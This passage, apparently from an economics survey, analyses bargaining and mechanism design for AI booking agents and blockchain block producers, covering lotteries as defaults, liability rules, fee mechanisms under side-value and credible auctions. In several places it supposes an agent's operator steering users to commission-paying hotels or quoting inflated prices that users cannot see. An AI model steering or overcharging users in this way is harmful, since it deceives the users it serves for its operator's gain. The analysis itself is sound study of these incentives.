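The lottery helps because it weakens the incentive to lie. When A is the default, a user can only sell, so they have an incentive to exaggerate *d*. With a coin toss, the user owns half of the right and may end up selling that half or buying the other. Exaggerating *d* raises the price either way, which helps a seller but hurts a buyer. For a user with a *d* of 1/2, the incentives to exaggerate and to understate *d* cancel out. This user gains least from the agreement, and Ausubel and colleagues describe such a party as the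 one "most confused about whether she is buying or selling."

If the default is a coin toss, the parties can instead use a simple auction that Cramton and colleagues analyse. Each party bids for the right to choose the hotel, and the higher bidder gets it and pays the other half of the winning bid. If values are uniformly distributed, each bids two thirds of what the right is worth to them. If *d* is $20 and *s* is $30, the user bids $13.33 and the intermediary bids $20. The agent books B and the intermediary pays the user $10. The user is then as well off as they would be on average with the coin toss, and the intermediary is $5 better off.

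The auction treats both parties as equal owners, so a party that owns more than 57.7% might refuse to take part. For more lopsided lotteries, Cramton and colleagues add a payment to the larger owner before the bidding starts. If the default is A three times out of four, the intermediary would pay the user $7.50 up front. The designer has to know how the values are distributed to calculate this payment, although the auction's rules don't depend on the distribution.

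The assumption that *d* and *s* come from the same distribution is hard to defend, since *d* measures a guest's preferences and *s* a commercial contract. *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)* (Segal and Whinston, 2011) gives a default that works without this assumption: a lottery that picks each option as often as the efficient mechanism would. If *s* is again the larger of two draws, hotel B is efficient in two thirds of requests, so the default should be B with probability 2/3.

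Users would take part because none of them expects to do worse than under the default. A user who ignored their own *d* and reported a random value from the distribution would face the same lottery over hotels as under the default and would receive the average user's payment, which the coordinator can set to zero. In a truthful mechanism, honest reporting is at least as good for the user as random reporting.

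### Could a service use such a default?

Lotteries have served as defaults before. The US Federal Communications Commission's plan to award mobile-phone licences by lottery inspired Cramton and colleagues' paper. They advised the applicants to form a cartel and auction the licence among themselves, with each applicant's chance in the lottery counting as a share. The applicants would have to do this before the draw, because afterwards the winner would own the whole licence and the impossibility result would again apply to resale.

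A booking agent would likewise have to negotiate first, toss the coin only if the negotiation failed, and then book whichever hotel came up. A user who wanted A and lost the toss could cancel and book A by hand. If that is easy, the user's real default is A, whatever the terms of service specify, so the lottery matters only if the user would lose something by refusing the agent's terms.

A fee can replace the subsidy if booking without the agent is enough trouble. Suppose a user who turns the agent down books A by hand, and this takes trouble worth *h*, which is the same for everyone and known to both parties. The coordinator can charge each user a fee of *h* at the start and spend it on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. Those payments never leave an honest user worse off than an ordinary booking at A, so even after the fee, the user is no worse off than when booking by hand. With uniform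 values on the $60 scale, the payments run an average deficit of $10 before the fee, so efficient agreement is possible without outside money exactly when *h* is at least $10.

This works only if the user must accept or reject the service as a whole. If the agent will book A for anyone who asks and offers a separate deal for B, users keep the convenience even when they refuse the deal, so the fee can no longer cover the payments needed to keep them honest. A rival agent that books A cheaply would have much the same effect. The choice between the two arrangements therefore sets the default, which is what users get if they refuse the deal.

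A *liability rule* may be more practical than a lottery. It would let the intermediary book B without asking if it paid the user a fixed amount. Segal and Whinston's analysis of property rights covers such rules, which also appear in pollution disputes, where a factory may pollute if it compensates its neighbours. To minimise the subsidy, the payment should equal the average loss of the party that has no say, which is $30 for the hotel user.

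Under this rule, without further bargaining, the intermediary books B whenever the commission exceeds $30. This secures $7.50 of the $10 average gain from choosing efficiently rather than always booking A. The parties can then bargain over the rest, and full efficiency requires a subsidy of only $2.50. A guaranteed $30 credit for every sponsored booking would therefore achieve much of what a mechanism would, without requiring the user to report anything.

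Under this rule, a user who loses $60 at B still gets only $30 back unless further bargaining prevents the booking, so the rule is voluntary only for users who accepted it before they knew their *d*. The amount of compensation also matters. Segal and Whinston show that if nobody subsidises the bargaining, compensation close to either end of the range produces less total value than giving one party the right to choose, so a $1 credit could be worse than no liability rule.

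Many requests involve several choices, and the default may assign them to different parties. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties who bargain over two assets. Each party has private values for either asset alone and for the pair. For an agent that books a trip, the assets could be the rights to choose the flight and the hotel. They are complements if having both is worth more than the two are worth separately. For example, the user may need a hotel near the airport, and the operator may earn a bonus for selling a package.

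Figueroa and Skreta find that efficient agreement is impossible if the user holds both rights by default and the rights are complements, as with a single hotel. If each party holds one right, efficient agreement can be possible, provided that completing the pair is often worth more than both parties could claim to lose by giving up their single rights. But if the rights are substitutes, dividing them makes efficient agreement impossible. Dividing control is therefore not always as helpful as the coin toss suggests.

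Efficiency is also sometimes possible when one party holds both rights and they are substitutes. That result relies on cases where an owner is better off with one asset than with two, for example because each patent has a maintenance fee. It probably has little relevance to an agent, since someone with the right to choose a flight can leave the choice to the other party at no cost.

### When a merchant must agree too

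So far the hotels' room rates and commissions have been fixed. Suppose instead that the request needs one particular merchant, and only the merchant knows its cost of supplying it. The user, the intermediary and the merchant can each refuse, and if any of them does, nothing happens.

Any commission from this merchant now cancels out of the sum, so the intermediary's side-value includes only what outsiders provide, such as advertising money or the resale value of data. Let the user's value, the intermediary's net cost and the merchant's cost be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The request is worth carrying out if the user's value exceeds the two costs combined. If the user's value is *v*, the expected gain is *v*³/6, which averages to 1/24 over all *v*.

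The required subsidy follows from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which give the whole gain to each of the three parties. The shortfall is therefore twice the expected gain, or 1/12. The coordinator can't recover any of this through fees, because a user with a value of 0, or an intermediary or merchant with a cost of 1, never takes part in a worthwhile deal and would refuse to pay. Ausubel and colleagues credit Steven Williams with the general rule that, with *n* parties, the shortfall before any fees is *n* − 1 times the expected gain.

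The table extends the example to a fourth party, such as a second merchant with a private cost. Its last column gives the share of the expected gain that the best truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism can achieve.

| Parties that must agree | Expected gain | Required subsidy | Best share without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and intermediary | 1/6 | 1/6 | 84% |
| One merchant as well | 1/24 | 1/12 | 59% |
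| Two merchants as well | 1/120 | 1/40 | 38% |

With one merchant, the best mechanism allows a deal only if the user's value exceeds the combined costs by at least 1/3. This rules out 19 of every 27 worthwhile deals, compared with 7 of every 16 when only the user and the intermediary have to agree.

Part of this loss comes from having separate companies. If the intermediary and the merchant merged into a firm that knew both costs, the expected gain would still be 1/24, but the subsidy would fall from 1/12 to 1/24. The merchant can also avoid the three-way problem by posting a price and a commission in advance, as the hotels in the earlier example do. It then takes no part in the bargaining, but it loses some customers who would have paid more than its cost and less than its posted price.

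The table's last column keeps falling as more parties join. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved that this pattern is general. They consider a proposal that passes only if everyone agrees, where each person privately knows what it is worth to them. If these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group passes an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that passing the proposal is efficient.

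Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why such failures happen. As in the haggling over hotel B, only the risk that a lie will prevent the change keeps people from understating their gains or exaggerating their losses. In a large group, one person's report hardly affects the decision, so this risk almost disappears.

Lehrer and Neeman's result allows neighbours' values to be closely correlated, as long as people far apart in the group know little about each other. With correlated values, a designer can often achieve efficiency by making each person's payment depend on what particular others report. Lehrer and Neeman rule this out by requiring that only the overall distribution of reports can matter, not who made them. Under this restriction, the outcome in a large group becomes independent of what anyone wants, so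 either nothing changes or the group forces the change on some of its members.

Oil fields are a real example. Pumping from a shared field is more efficient under a single operator, but all the owners have to agree on how to divide the proceeds. According to one study, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully under joint operation in 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States.

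An AI agent rarely needs the consent of hundreds of parties to handle one request. A trip with a flight, a hotel and a concert ticket might need the consent of three merchants, and only if no other airline, hotel or ticket seller would do. The millions of users of a service don't form such a group as long as each can accept or refuse a deal without affecting the others. They would form one if a single steering policy required every user's consent.

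Replaceable merchants also change which default is best. Segal and Whinston find that with more than two parties, the default with the highest expected value no longer minimizes the subsidy. A better default raises what the parties could achieve if any one of them dropped out, which limits how much each can demand by threatening to refuse. For a hotel booking, the default could include a third hotel ready to take the guest on agreed terms. The better the user considers that hotel as a substitute for B, the less B can gain by exaggerating its costs.

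## What changes when the party with the side-value also makes the choice?

The bargaining in the previous section relied on a neutral coordinator who books whichever hotel the rules prescribe. An intermediary that does the booking itself can depart from the rules whenever another choice brings it more in fees and side-value. Bahrani and colleagues proved that, with such an intermediary, a mechanism that is dominant-strategy truthful and intermediary-compatible cannot charge users anything and cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest possible welfare.

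Their intermediary is the block producer, which picks and orders the transactions in the next block of a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Some transactions give it a chance to profit. Suppose a user buys ether from an automated market maker, a program that exchanges one digital token for another at a price that moves with every trade. The purchase raises the program's price for ether. A producer that includes the purchase in its block can buy ether more cheaply elsewhere and sell it to the program immediately after the user's trade. It can also buy from the program just before the user does, which makes the user's purchase more expensive. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Otter* that such "sandwich attacks" can force users to trade at the worst price they said they would tolerate. Profits of this kind, known as maximal extractable value (MEV), are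 a form of side-value.

### The model for any intermediary

Each user submits one request *t*, which is worth *v*ₜ to them if the intermediary carries it out, together with a bid *b*ₜ. The intermediary then picks a set *R* of requests from the sets it is able to handle. Two fixed rules determine the money:

- The *payment rule* sets the amount *p*ₜ that each user in *R* pays the intermediary. It is never negative and never more than the user's bid. Users outside *R* pay nothing.
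- The *burning rule* sets an amount *q* that the intermediary must give up. The protocol can destroy this money or pass it to someone else, such as a foundation.

Both amounts can depend on *R* and on everyone's bids. They cannot depend on the side-value *s*(*R*), because the intermediary doesn't report it. The intermediary picks the set that maximises

*s*(*R*) + the sum of *p*ₜ over all requests in *R* − *q*.

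On a blockchain, the protocol's code enforces both rules, so the producer controls only the choice of *R*. (Research on credible auctions also lets the auctioneer tamper with the payments.)

A mechanism is intermediary-compatible here if the set it recommends always maximises the sum above, with ties broken in a fixed order. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design in a Post-MEV World*, the 2024 version of Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden's paper, also requires that the intermediary cannot gain by submitting fake requests. The proofs below don't need this condition.

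With a passive intermediary, a fixed price works for both users and the intermediary. Suppose the intermediary must burn $2 for every request it carries out. Users who bid at least $2 pay $2, and users who bid less would pay their bid if served. The intermediary breaks even on users who bid at least $2 and would lose money on anyone else, so it has no reason to break the rule of serving only those who bid at least $2. Users can simply bid what the request is worth to them. The burn also prevents secret discounts, because an intermediary that kept the $2 could let a user with a lower value bid $2 and then return part of the money.

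Even a passive intermediary can exploit its control in other ways. In *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025) describe a producer that threatens to leave out anyone who doesn't privately pay it an extra $5. Intermediary-compatibility does not rule this out, because it only concerns the producer's choice after the bids are in. Ganesh and colleagues find that, among deterministic mechanisms without encrypted bids, only posted prices withstand such threats while keeping honest behaviour best for users and producers, and only if there is room for every request. In *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary*, Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) study a platform that controls which bids reach a seller, and markets for AI agents are one of their motivations. The platform seeks only revenue and has no side-value, yet in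 some cases it captures nearly everything the seller could have earned alone.

### Why the mechanism cannot charge users

Now suppose the intermediary has side-value. A user values a request at $5. The price is still $2, and the intermediary must burn all of it. The table shows what the user gains from three possible bids.

| User's bid | Side-value $0 | Side-value $1.50 | Side-value $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
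| $0 | $0 (no service) | $0 (no service) | $5 |
| $1 | $0 (no service) | $4 | $4 |
| $2 | $3 | $3 | $3 |

If the side-value is $3, the intermediary will serve a user who bids nothing, because it still gains $1 after burning $2. If the side-value is zero, the user has to bid $2 to be served. The user doesn't know the side-value, so no single bid is best in every case.

The mechanism could still instruct the intermediary to refuse bids below $2. But an intermediary with a side-value of $3 would give up a $1 gain by obeying, so the mechanism would no longer be intermediary-compatible. Bahrani and colleagues prove that no choice of payment and burning rules avoids this dilemma unless users pay nothing.

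Suppose a mechanism meets both conditions and still charges someone. By the revelation principle, we can assume that honest bids are best. Then for some bids and side-values, the intermediary picks a set *R* of requests that includes one from a user, Ann, who pays a positive amount. The proof compares this case with one where the intermediary is far more eager to serve the requests in *R*.

Let *P* be the sum of all bids, and let *Q* be the amount the intermediary would have to burn for *R* if Ann bid zero and everyone else bid as before. We raise the side-value of each request in *R* by more than *P* + *Q* and reduce the side-value of every other request to zero.

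Suppose Ann bids zero under these new side-values. If the intermediary drops any request in *R*, it loses more than *P* + *Q* in side-value. In return, it can gain at most *P* in extra fees, since nobody pays more than their bid, and save at most *Q* in burned money. The intermediary therefore still serves everyone in *R*, including Ann, who pays nothing.

An honest bid has to be at least as good for her as a dishonest one, so with the new side-values it must also get her the service for free.

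But if Ann bids honestly, the intermediary picks *R* again. The bids, fees and burns are the same as at the start, when *R* was the best set. The new side-values raise *R*'s value to the intermediary by at least as much as they raise any other set's, so *R* is still the best. Payments depend only on the set and the bids, so Ann pays the same positive amount as before. This contradicts the conclusion that she pays nothing.

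In the $2 example, a side-value above $2 is enough to get Ann free service. The proof uses a much larger side-value to cover every possible pair of rules.

The theorem holds even if the intermediary can carry out all requests at once, so it does not depend on scarcity. It also holds for simple side-values, whether each request adds its own amount or the intermediary cares about only one particular set of requests. The burn can even be negative, meaning that an outsider subsidises the intermediary, as long as the subsidy has some limit for any given bids.

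One mechanism that remains has no payments or burns, and the intermediary serves whichever set it likes best. Bids have no effect, so users cannot gain by lying. A free service that earns all its money from side-value works much the same way.

### What the theorem assumes about side-value

The theorem requires a mechanism to work however large the side-value is, but if everyone knows an upper limit, users can pay. Suppose the side-value in the example never exceeds $3. The rules could make the intermediary burn $5 instead of $2 whenever it serves someone who bids less than $2. It would then always lose money by serving such a user, but it could still serve anyone who bids $2. Users with a value above $2 would bid honestly and pay $2, and the intermediary would have no reason to deviate.

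A mechanism could also make low bids ineligible, so that the intermediary cannot serve them. Bahrani and colleagues exclude this from their main model, in which the producer can include any transaction it wants, but they explain how private rebates would defeat it. A user could officially bid $2 and arrange to get the money back. An intermediary with a side-value of $3 would agree, because it would still gain $1. The user would again have to guess the side-value, this time to decide how large a rebate to demand. Private rebates would defeat the $5 burn in the same way.

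Bahrani and colleagues also allow users to receive money, so we can apply the theorem to the hotel example. If hotel A is the default, the "request" is permission to book B instead. Granting it costs the user *d*, which lies between $0 and $60, so the user's bid is negative. A user who bids −$20 is asking for $20. If the lowest permitted bid is −$60, the theorem implies that every user whose booking the agent moves to B must receive exactly $60.

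The reason is the same as before. With a large enough commission, the agent would book B even for a user who demands $60, so a user with a *d* of $20 would demand $60 too, unless the rules already entitled them to that much. But an operator that must pay $60 for every switch will never switch for a commission below $60. If commissions actually range from $0 to $60, the agent always books A, and the parties lose the entire $10 average gain from choosing efficiently.

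It also helps here if commissions are known never to exceed $60. The rules can then offer every user $30 for a booking at B and require the operator to pay $60 if it books B for someone who refused the offer. The operator would never gain from such a booking, so users can accept or refuse honestly. For those who accept, the agent books B whenever the commission is above $30. This has the same result as a fixed price of $30 and secures $7.50 of the $10.

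### How much welfare a free service can lose

If nobody pays, users cannot show the intermediary how much a request matters to them. Suppose two people ask an agent for the last table at a restaurant, which is worth $100 to the first and $1 to the second. The agent's operator earns nothing from serving the first person and 10 cents from serving the second, perhaps because the second person's data is useful to an advertiser. The agent books the table for the second person, producing a total value of $1.10 instead of $100. It would make the same choice if the table were worth $10,000 to the first person, so the mechanism cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum total value.

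The burning rule doesn't solve this problem, because bids cost nothing. Suppose the operator had to burn $1 whenever it passed over the highest bidder. With honest bids, it would serve the first person. But the second person would bid $101 and get the table.

Bahrani and colleagues use this idea to extend the result to every possible burning rule. They consider two requests, *y* and *z*, only one of which the intermediary can carry out. It has no side-value for *y*, and its side-value for *z* is slightly more than it would have to burn for serving *z*. By the first theorem, users pay nothing, so the intermediary serves *z*. Now let the user behind *y* raise their bid while everything else stays the same. There are three possibilities:

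- A higher bid gets *y* served. A user with the original, lower value would then make the same bid and receive the service for free, so honesty would not be a dominant strategy.
- The intermediary serves *z* at every bid. The value of *y* can then be arbitrarily high, and the fraction of the maximum welfare that the mechanism achieves falls towards zero.
- Some bid raises the burns so much that the intermediary serves nobody. If that bid is honest, welfare is zero although serving either user would have created value.

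The first is impossible in a truthful mechanism, and each of the others rules out a guarantee.

If users paid their bids, the first person could get the restaurant table by bidding a little more than $1.10. Bitcoin uses this kind of auction, called a first-price auction, and so did Ethereum until 2021. The auction is intermediary-compatible if it recommends the set with the highest sum of bids and side-value. But it is not dominant-strategy truthful, because the first person has to guess both the other bid and the side-value.

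In the less extreme hotel example, if the user and the operator don't pay each other, the agent books B whenever the commission is positive. With *d* and *s* uniform between $0 and $60, the average loss to users equals the average commission. Always booking B is therefore no better on average than always booking A, and the parties again miss the whole $10 gain.

### When the damage is limited

In practice, side-values may be small. Bahrani and colleagues return to the fixed price and let the intermediary serve the requests that give it the highest total of fees and side-value. A user can no longer be sure that an honest bid is best, but the most they can gain by underbidding depends on the side-value of their own request.

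By underbidding, a user can save at most the request's *maximum marginal side-value*, which is the largest amount by which adding the request to any feasible set can increase the intermediary's side-value. Suppose this is 50 cents, the price is $2, and the request is worth $5 to the user. A bid below $1.50 always fails, because the intermediary would have to cover a shortfall of more than 50 cents. A bid above $2 doesn't help, because the user already qualifies at $2. The user can therefore save at most 50 cents. This result assumes that the intermediary can drop any request without affecting its ability to handle the others.

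The maximum matters because side-values can interact. If a hotel pays an agent's operator $50 for every tenth booking, the operator earns an average of $5 per booking, but the tenth booking is worth $50 to it. A user who might be the tenth guest could gain up to $50 by underbidding, if the price is at least $50.

The bound applies to each user separately. Bahrani and colleagues give the example of a direct payment between two blockchain users, which normally offers the block producer no chance to profit. A user making such a payment can follow the recommended bid without worrying about the side-value of other people's transactions. A user whose request to an AI agent earns no commission and produces no useful data would be in the same position, but only if the user knows that the request has no side-value.

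The second bound concerns welfare, and it applies to the free service. Let *S* be the side-value of the set the intermediary likes best, and let *U* be the total user value of the set that is best for users. Suppose *S* is at least β times *U*. No set can have a total value above *S* + *U*, which is at most *S* + *S*/β. The free service always achieves at least *S*, because the intermediary picks its favourite set and user values are never negative. The service therefore secures at least

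*S* / (*S* + *S*/β) = β/(β + 1)

of the maximum welfare.

If the side-value is as large as the user value, β is 1 and the guarantee is 50%. In the restaurant example, β is 0.001, so the guarantee is about 0.1%. The agent actually achieves 1.1%, because the $1 that the table is worth to the second person also counts.

For the two hotels in the first section, worth $60 and $40 to the user, a $10 commission from B gives a β of 1/6 and a guarantee of one seventh. Booking B actually produces $50 of welfare out of a possible $60, or 83%, because the room is still worth $40 to the user. The guarantee is much lower because it counts only side-value. For the same reason, a high guarantee is little evidence of how well users do. With a β of 9, the service secures at least 90% of the maximum welfare even if the requests it carries out are worthless to the users who made them.

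### Comparison with Myerson and Satterthwaite

Both this result and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concern private values and incentives to misreport them, but Bahrani and colleagues call the resemblance superficial. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result comes from a conflict between efficiency and a balanced budget, while the result for active intermediaries comes from a conflict between the user's incentives and those of the party that carries out the choice. Bahrani and colleagues' first theorem does not require efficiency or a balanced budget, since the intermediary may have to burn money.

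| | Myerson and Satterthwaite | Bahrani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the choice | A coordinator who follows the rules | The intermediary |
| Who reports a private value | Both parties | Only the users |
| When honesty must be best for a user | On average, if the other party is honest | Whatever the others bid and whatever the side-value is |
| What limits the intermediary's behaviour | Its report must be honest on average | Its choice must bring it the most fees and side-value |
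| Possible side-values | A known distribution that makes it uncertain which choice is efficient | Anything, without a known limit |
| Voluntary participation | Nobody who knows their own value expects to lose | No user pays more than their bid |
| Outside money | Not allowed; a large enough subsidy permits efficiency | Burning and limited subsidies allowed; neither helps |
| What is impossible | Full efficiency | Charging users, or guaranteeing any fraction of maximum welfare |
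| What remains possible | At least half of the expected gain from trade | Free service at the intermediary's discretion |

Neither theorem implies the other. Suppose first that a neutral coordinator makes the hotel booking, and that *d* and *s* are uniform between $0 and $60. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out efficient bargaining without a subsidy. But the coordinator can propose a switch to B for a fixed payment of $30, and the user and the operator can each accept or refuse the deal. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both, and money changes hands if both accept. So the conclusion of Bahrani and colleagues' first theorem is false in this setting, while Myerson and Satterthwaite's holds.

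If an outsider subsidises the bargaining and a neutral coordinator makes the choice, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments make that choice efficient, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's obstacle disappears. But if the operator makes the choice and reports nothing, Bahrani and colleagues' result still applies. The subsidy cannot help because the payments to users can't depend on the operator's side-value.

The operator could also report its side-value, to try to make the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments work again. It would still pay *d* for B, and so book the efficient hotel, while the outsider would top up the user's payment to the reported *s*. The operator's report would then affect only the outsider's bill, so the operator would be indifferent between lying and being honest. It could report a commission of $1,000 and ask the user for half of the proceeds.

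Another difference is that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem holds even for Bayesian truthful mechanisms, while the theorems for active intermediaries do not. Suppose the user names a payment for accepting hotel B, and the agent may book B only if its operator pays that amount. The operator will pay whenever its commission is higher than the payment. A user who thinks every commission between $0 and $60 is equally likely does best to ask for the midpoint between *d* and $60, which is $40 if *d* is $20. Asking for more would bring in more money per switch but lose too many switches.

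This arrangement is intermediary-compatible, and by the revelation principle it has a Bayesian truthful counterpart. It yields $7.50 of the $10 average gain, with $5 going to the user and $2.50 to the operator. Bahrani and colleagues' theorems do not rule it out, because the best demand depends on what the user believes about commissions. A user with the wrong beliefs will ask for too much or too little.

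Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies whether a coordinator or the operator makes the final booking, because it covers any game in which the user can insist on the default and nobody provides a subsidy. An agent that controls the choice can therefore achieve at most 84% of the gain in this example, the same limit as for a neutral coordinator. Requiring that users have a simple best bid adds the further restrictions that Bahrani and colleagues found.

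### Taking away the power to exclude requests

Shi and colleagues' work on automated market makers provides a partial test of whether control over the choice causes the problem. Their block producer may want to trade for itself, like any user. They compare a producer that can leave out other people's orders with one that cannot.

If the producer cannot exclude orders and there is room for all of them, honesty can be a dominant strategy for everyone, including the producer. Shi and colleagues prove this by constructing a mechanism, Otter, that processes all orders in a block together, so their sequence doesn't matter and the producer has no more power than an ordinary trader. Any leftover tokens go to a community fund, and the producer gets no fee that depends on the trades.

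If the producer can exclude orders and space is limited, no useful mechanism of this kind exists. The proof starts from a block in which some seller expects to receive a positive amount. Now suppose that very many people with a low asking price are waiting to sell. A block has room for only a few of them, and the market maker can pay out only a limited total, so at least one of them must expect to gain almost nothing. If that seller is the producer, it can discard the waiting orders, recreate the original block, and take the place of the seller who expected a positive amount. With enough people waiting, this always pays better than following the rules.

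Shi and colleagues also prove that a fee for the producer cannot vary with the outcome. A fee that did vary would change what a producer with its own order gains from each bid, and so give it a reason to misreport. The proof relies on the uniqueness of truthful payments, which Nisan also uses for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments.

Otter's success depends both on the ban on exclusion and on the producer's private value being a wish to trade the same two tokens as everyone else. The producer can submit this wish as an ordinary order. A hotel commission would be different, because it comes from a contract outside the mechanism. An agent could also honour every request and still steer each one to the hotel that pays it most.

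## What if the intermediary cannot bind itself to its own rules?

The block producer in the previous section chooses which requests to carry out, but the blockchain's code fixes what everyone pays. A company that operates an AI agent usually has more freedom. It runs the rules on its own computers, deals with each user separately, and can change its mind once it knows what a request is worth. It lacks *commitment*, the ability to bind itself to rules that it would later prefer to break. This lack of commitment can do harm even if the company has no side-value, and even if it wants the best for everyone.

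### A well-meaning intermediary

*Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary* (Eilat and Pauzner, 2021) studies an intermediary whose only aim is to maximise the combined gain of a buyer and a seller with private values. The intermediary first decides which answers each party may give. The parties then answer or walk away, and the intermediary decides whether they trade and at what price. It cannot refuse a trade it believes is worthwhile.

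The best unsubsidised rule depends on refusing some bookings that would create value. In the hotel example, with values uniform between $0 and $60, it books B only if the commission *s* exceeds the user's loss *d* by at least $15. Suppose a benevolent coordinator, with no commission of its own, learns that the loss is $20 and the commission is $30. The rule prescribes A, but B would create $10 more value, so a coordinator not bound by the rule books B. If it learned both numbers exactly in every case, it would always pick the efficient hotel, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out that outcome without a subsidy.

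The coordinator can avoid this problem by learning less. It asks the user only whether *d* is below $30, and the operator only whether *s* is above $30. If both say yes, it books B and the operator pays the user $30. If only the operator says yes, the coordinator knows that both numbers lie between $30 and $60. Because *d* and *s* are then equal on average, it has no reason to prefer B, although B would be better in half of these cases. The same holds if only the user says yes, because both numbers then lie between $0 and $30. By asking coarse questions, the coordinator can refuse some worthwhile deals without knowing which ones they are.

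The result is the same as with a fixed price of $30, which yields an average gain of $7.50, compared with $8.44 for a coordinator that can commit to its rules.

If the coordinator asks a more detailed question, the average gain rises, but the payments needed to keep both parties honest exceed what it collects. Suppose it asks each party whether its number is in the lowest, middle or highest third of the range, and books B if the operator's third is above the user's. The average gain rises to $8.89. When the user is in the lowest third and the operator is in the highest, the user could have claimed the middle third and still made the deal, so the user must receive $40. The operator could also have claimed the middle third, so it pays only $20. The coordinator has to cover the $20 difference in one request out of nine, which leaves an average shortfall of $2.22 per request.

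The coordinator would have to refuse more deals to eliminate the deficit, and each refusal would have to make sense given what it knows. Eilat and Pauzner prove that with uniform values, no division into finer ranges does better than the best fixed price. Because the average of each range is its midpoint, the coordinator has little room to adjust the ranges. If it redraws them to refuse another group of deals, a neighbouring group adds more to the deficit than the refusal saves.

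With other distributions, the intermediary can do better than a fixed price. In one of the paper's examples, the buyer's values cluster near 0.4 and 1, and the seller's near 0 and 0.6. The intermediary asks each party whether its value is high or low, and sets a price of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 depending on the answers. It refuses the trade only when the buyer reports a low value and the seller a high one, because the seller then values the object more on average. This yields a gain of about 0.42, compared with 0.32 for the best fixed price. However, the best set of questions always has a finite number of possible answers, and under standard assumptions about the distributions it does strictly worse than a mechanism whose rules the intermediary is bound to follow.

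Software could make up for the coordinator's inability to commit by hiding information from it. In the uniform case, a program could run the sealed-offer game described earlier and reveal only its recommendation and the price. When it recommends staying at A, the user's loss exceeds the commission by $11.74 on average, so the coordinator is willing to follow the recommendation. The parties then get the full $8.44. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI systems could credibly commit to erasing private information, which people and organisations cannot reliably do. But an agent that reads a user's email and remembers earlier bookings may know *d* quite precisely without asking.

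### An intermediary that can only recommend

Some agents advise and leave the decision to others. *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies an intermediary that seeks revenue and can commit to its rules but cannot force a trade. The seller knows the item's quality, which affects the seller's cost and the item's value to the buyer. The intermediary collects reports from the buyer and seller and recommends whether to trade.

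If the parties must have reason both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation, the intermediary must either always recommend trade or never recommend it, so its advice carries no information. This is because a party can lie in its report and then also ignore the advice.

This result doesn't apply to an intermediary that can block trades. But Fan and colleagues find that such an intermediary earns most by letting through items below a quality threshold, which is higher for keener buyers. Sellers of better items trade less often and may leave the market. The power to block trades therefore makes the intermediary's advice informative but doesn't necessarily lead buyers to better products.

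### Cheating that nobody can detect

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the two highest bids are $100 and $70, and the auctioneer charges the winner $99. The winner has no grounds for complaint because, as far as the winner knows, another bidder offered $99.

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who wants revenue and communicates with each bidder in private. A *safe deviation* is a departure from the rules in which what each bidder sees could also have happened if the auctioneer had followed them. An auction is *credible* if no safe deviation would bring the auctioneer more revenue than following the rules.

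They assume that bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, which meets a standard regularity condition, and consider auctions that maximise revenue and charge only the winner. No such auction can be credible, dominant-strategy truthful and *static*, meaning that each bidder acts only once and without learning anything about the other bids. Each of the three common formats has two of these properties:

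| Auction | Static | Dominant-strategy truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price: the winner pays their own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending: the price rises until one bidder remains | No | Yes | Yes |

In a static auction, a bidder can have a dominant strategy only if their payment depends on other people's bids, which the auctioneer can misreport. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can invent a rival bid to push up the price, but risks the real bidder dropping out. If the auctioneer has set the best possible minimum price, this risk outweighs the benefit.

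The auctioneer may not benefit from being free to cheat. Suppose there are two bidders with values uniform between $0 and $60, and the minimum price is $30. An honest second-price auction earns $25 on average. If the auctioneer secretly charges winners their full bids, it earns $35 as long as bidders suspect nothing. Once they expect it, the auction is effectively first-price. They bid less, average revenue returns to $25, and they no longer have a simple best bid.

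Akbarpour and Li also describe a middleman who passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10% commission. The middleman can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. An AI agent could do the same if the user never sees the merchant's price.

How much an operator could gain depends on the market. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to markets for computing services, and the buyer in its main example is a personal AI agent. In its simulated markets, manipulating prices gains the operator at most 0.02% of the total value, and fake bids gain it between 0.9% and 2.2%. Neither reduces the total value. The paper also shows that an operator with no financial interest in the payments can be credible under certain conditions, but that the problem returns if the operator has even a small ownership stake.

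The operator may also collude with one participant. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) gives the seller private information too, and calls an auction strongly credible only if the seller and a bidder cannot both profit from a hidden deal. This is a demanding standard for an agent whose operator negotiates commissions with individual merchants. Cryptography can prevent some forms of cheating, but *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) notes that an auctioneer using private channels can commit to different sets of bids with different bidders.

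### Loyal agents that represent different users

*Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2018) assumes that each mediator represents a group of users and wants only to minimise their total cost. But the mechanism receives reports only from the mediators, who can misreport what their users want.

Suppose AI assistants have to agree on where along a railway line their users will meet. Each user wants to travel as short a distance as possible, and nobody can pay anyone else. If users reported their locations directly, the mechanism could choose the median. This minimises total travel, and no user can bring the meeting closer by lying.

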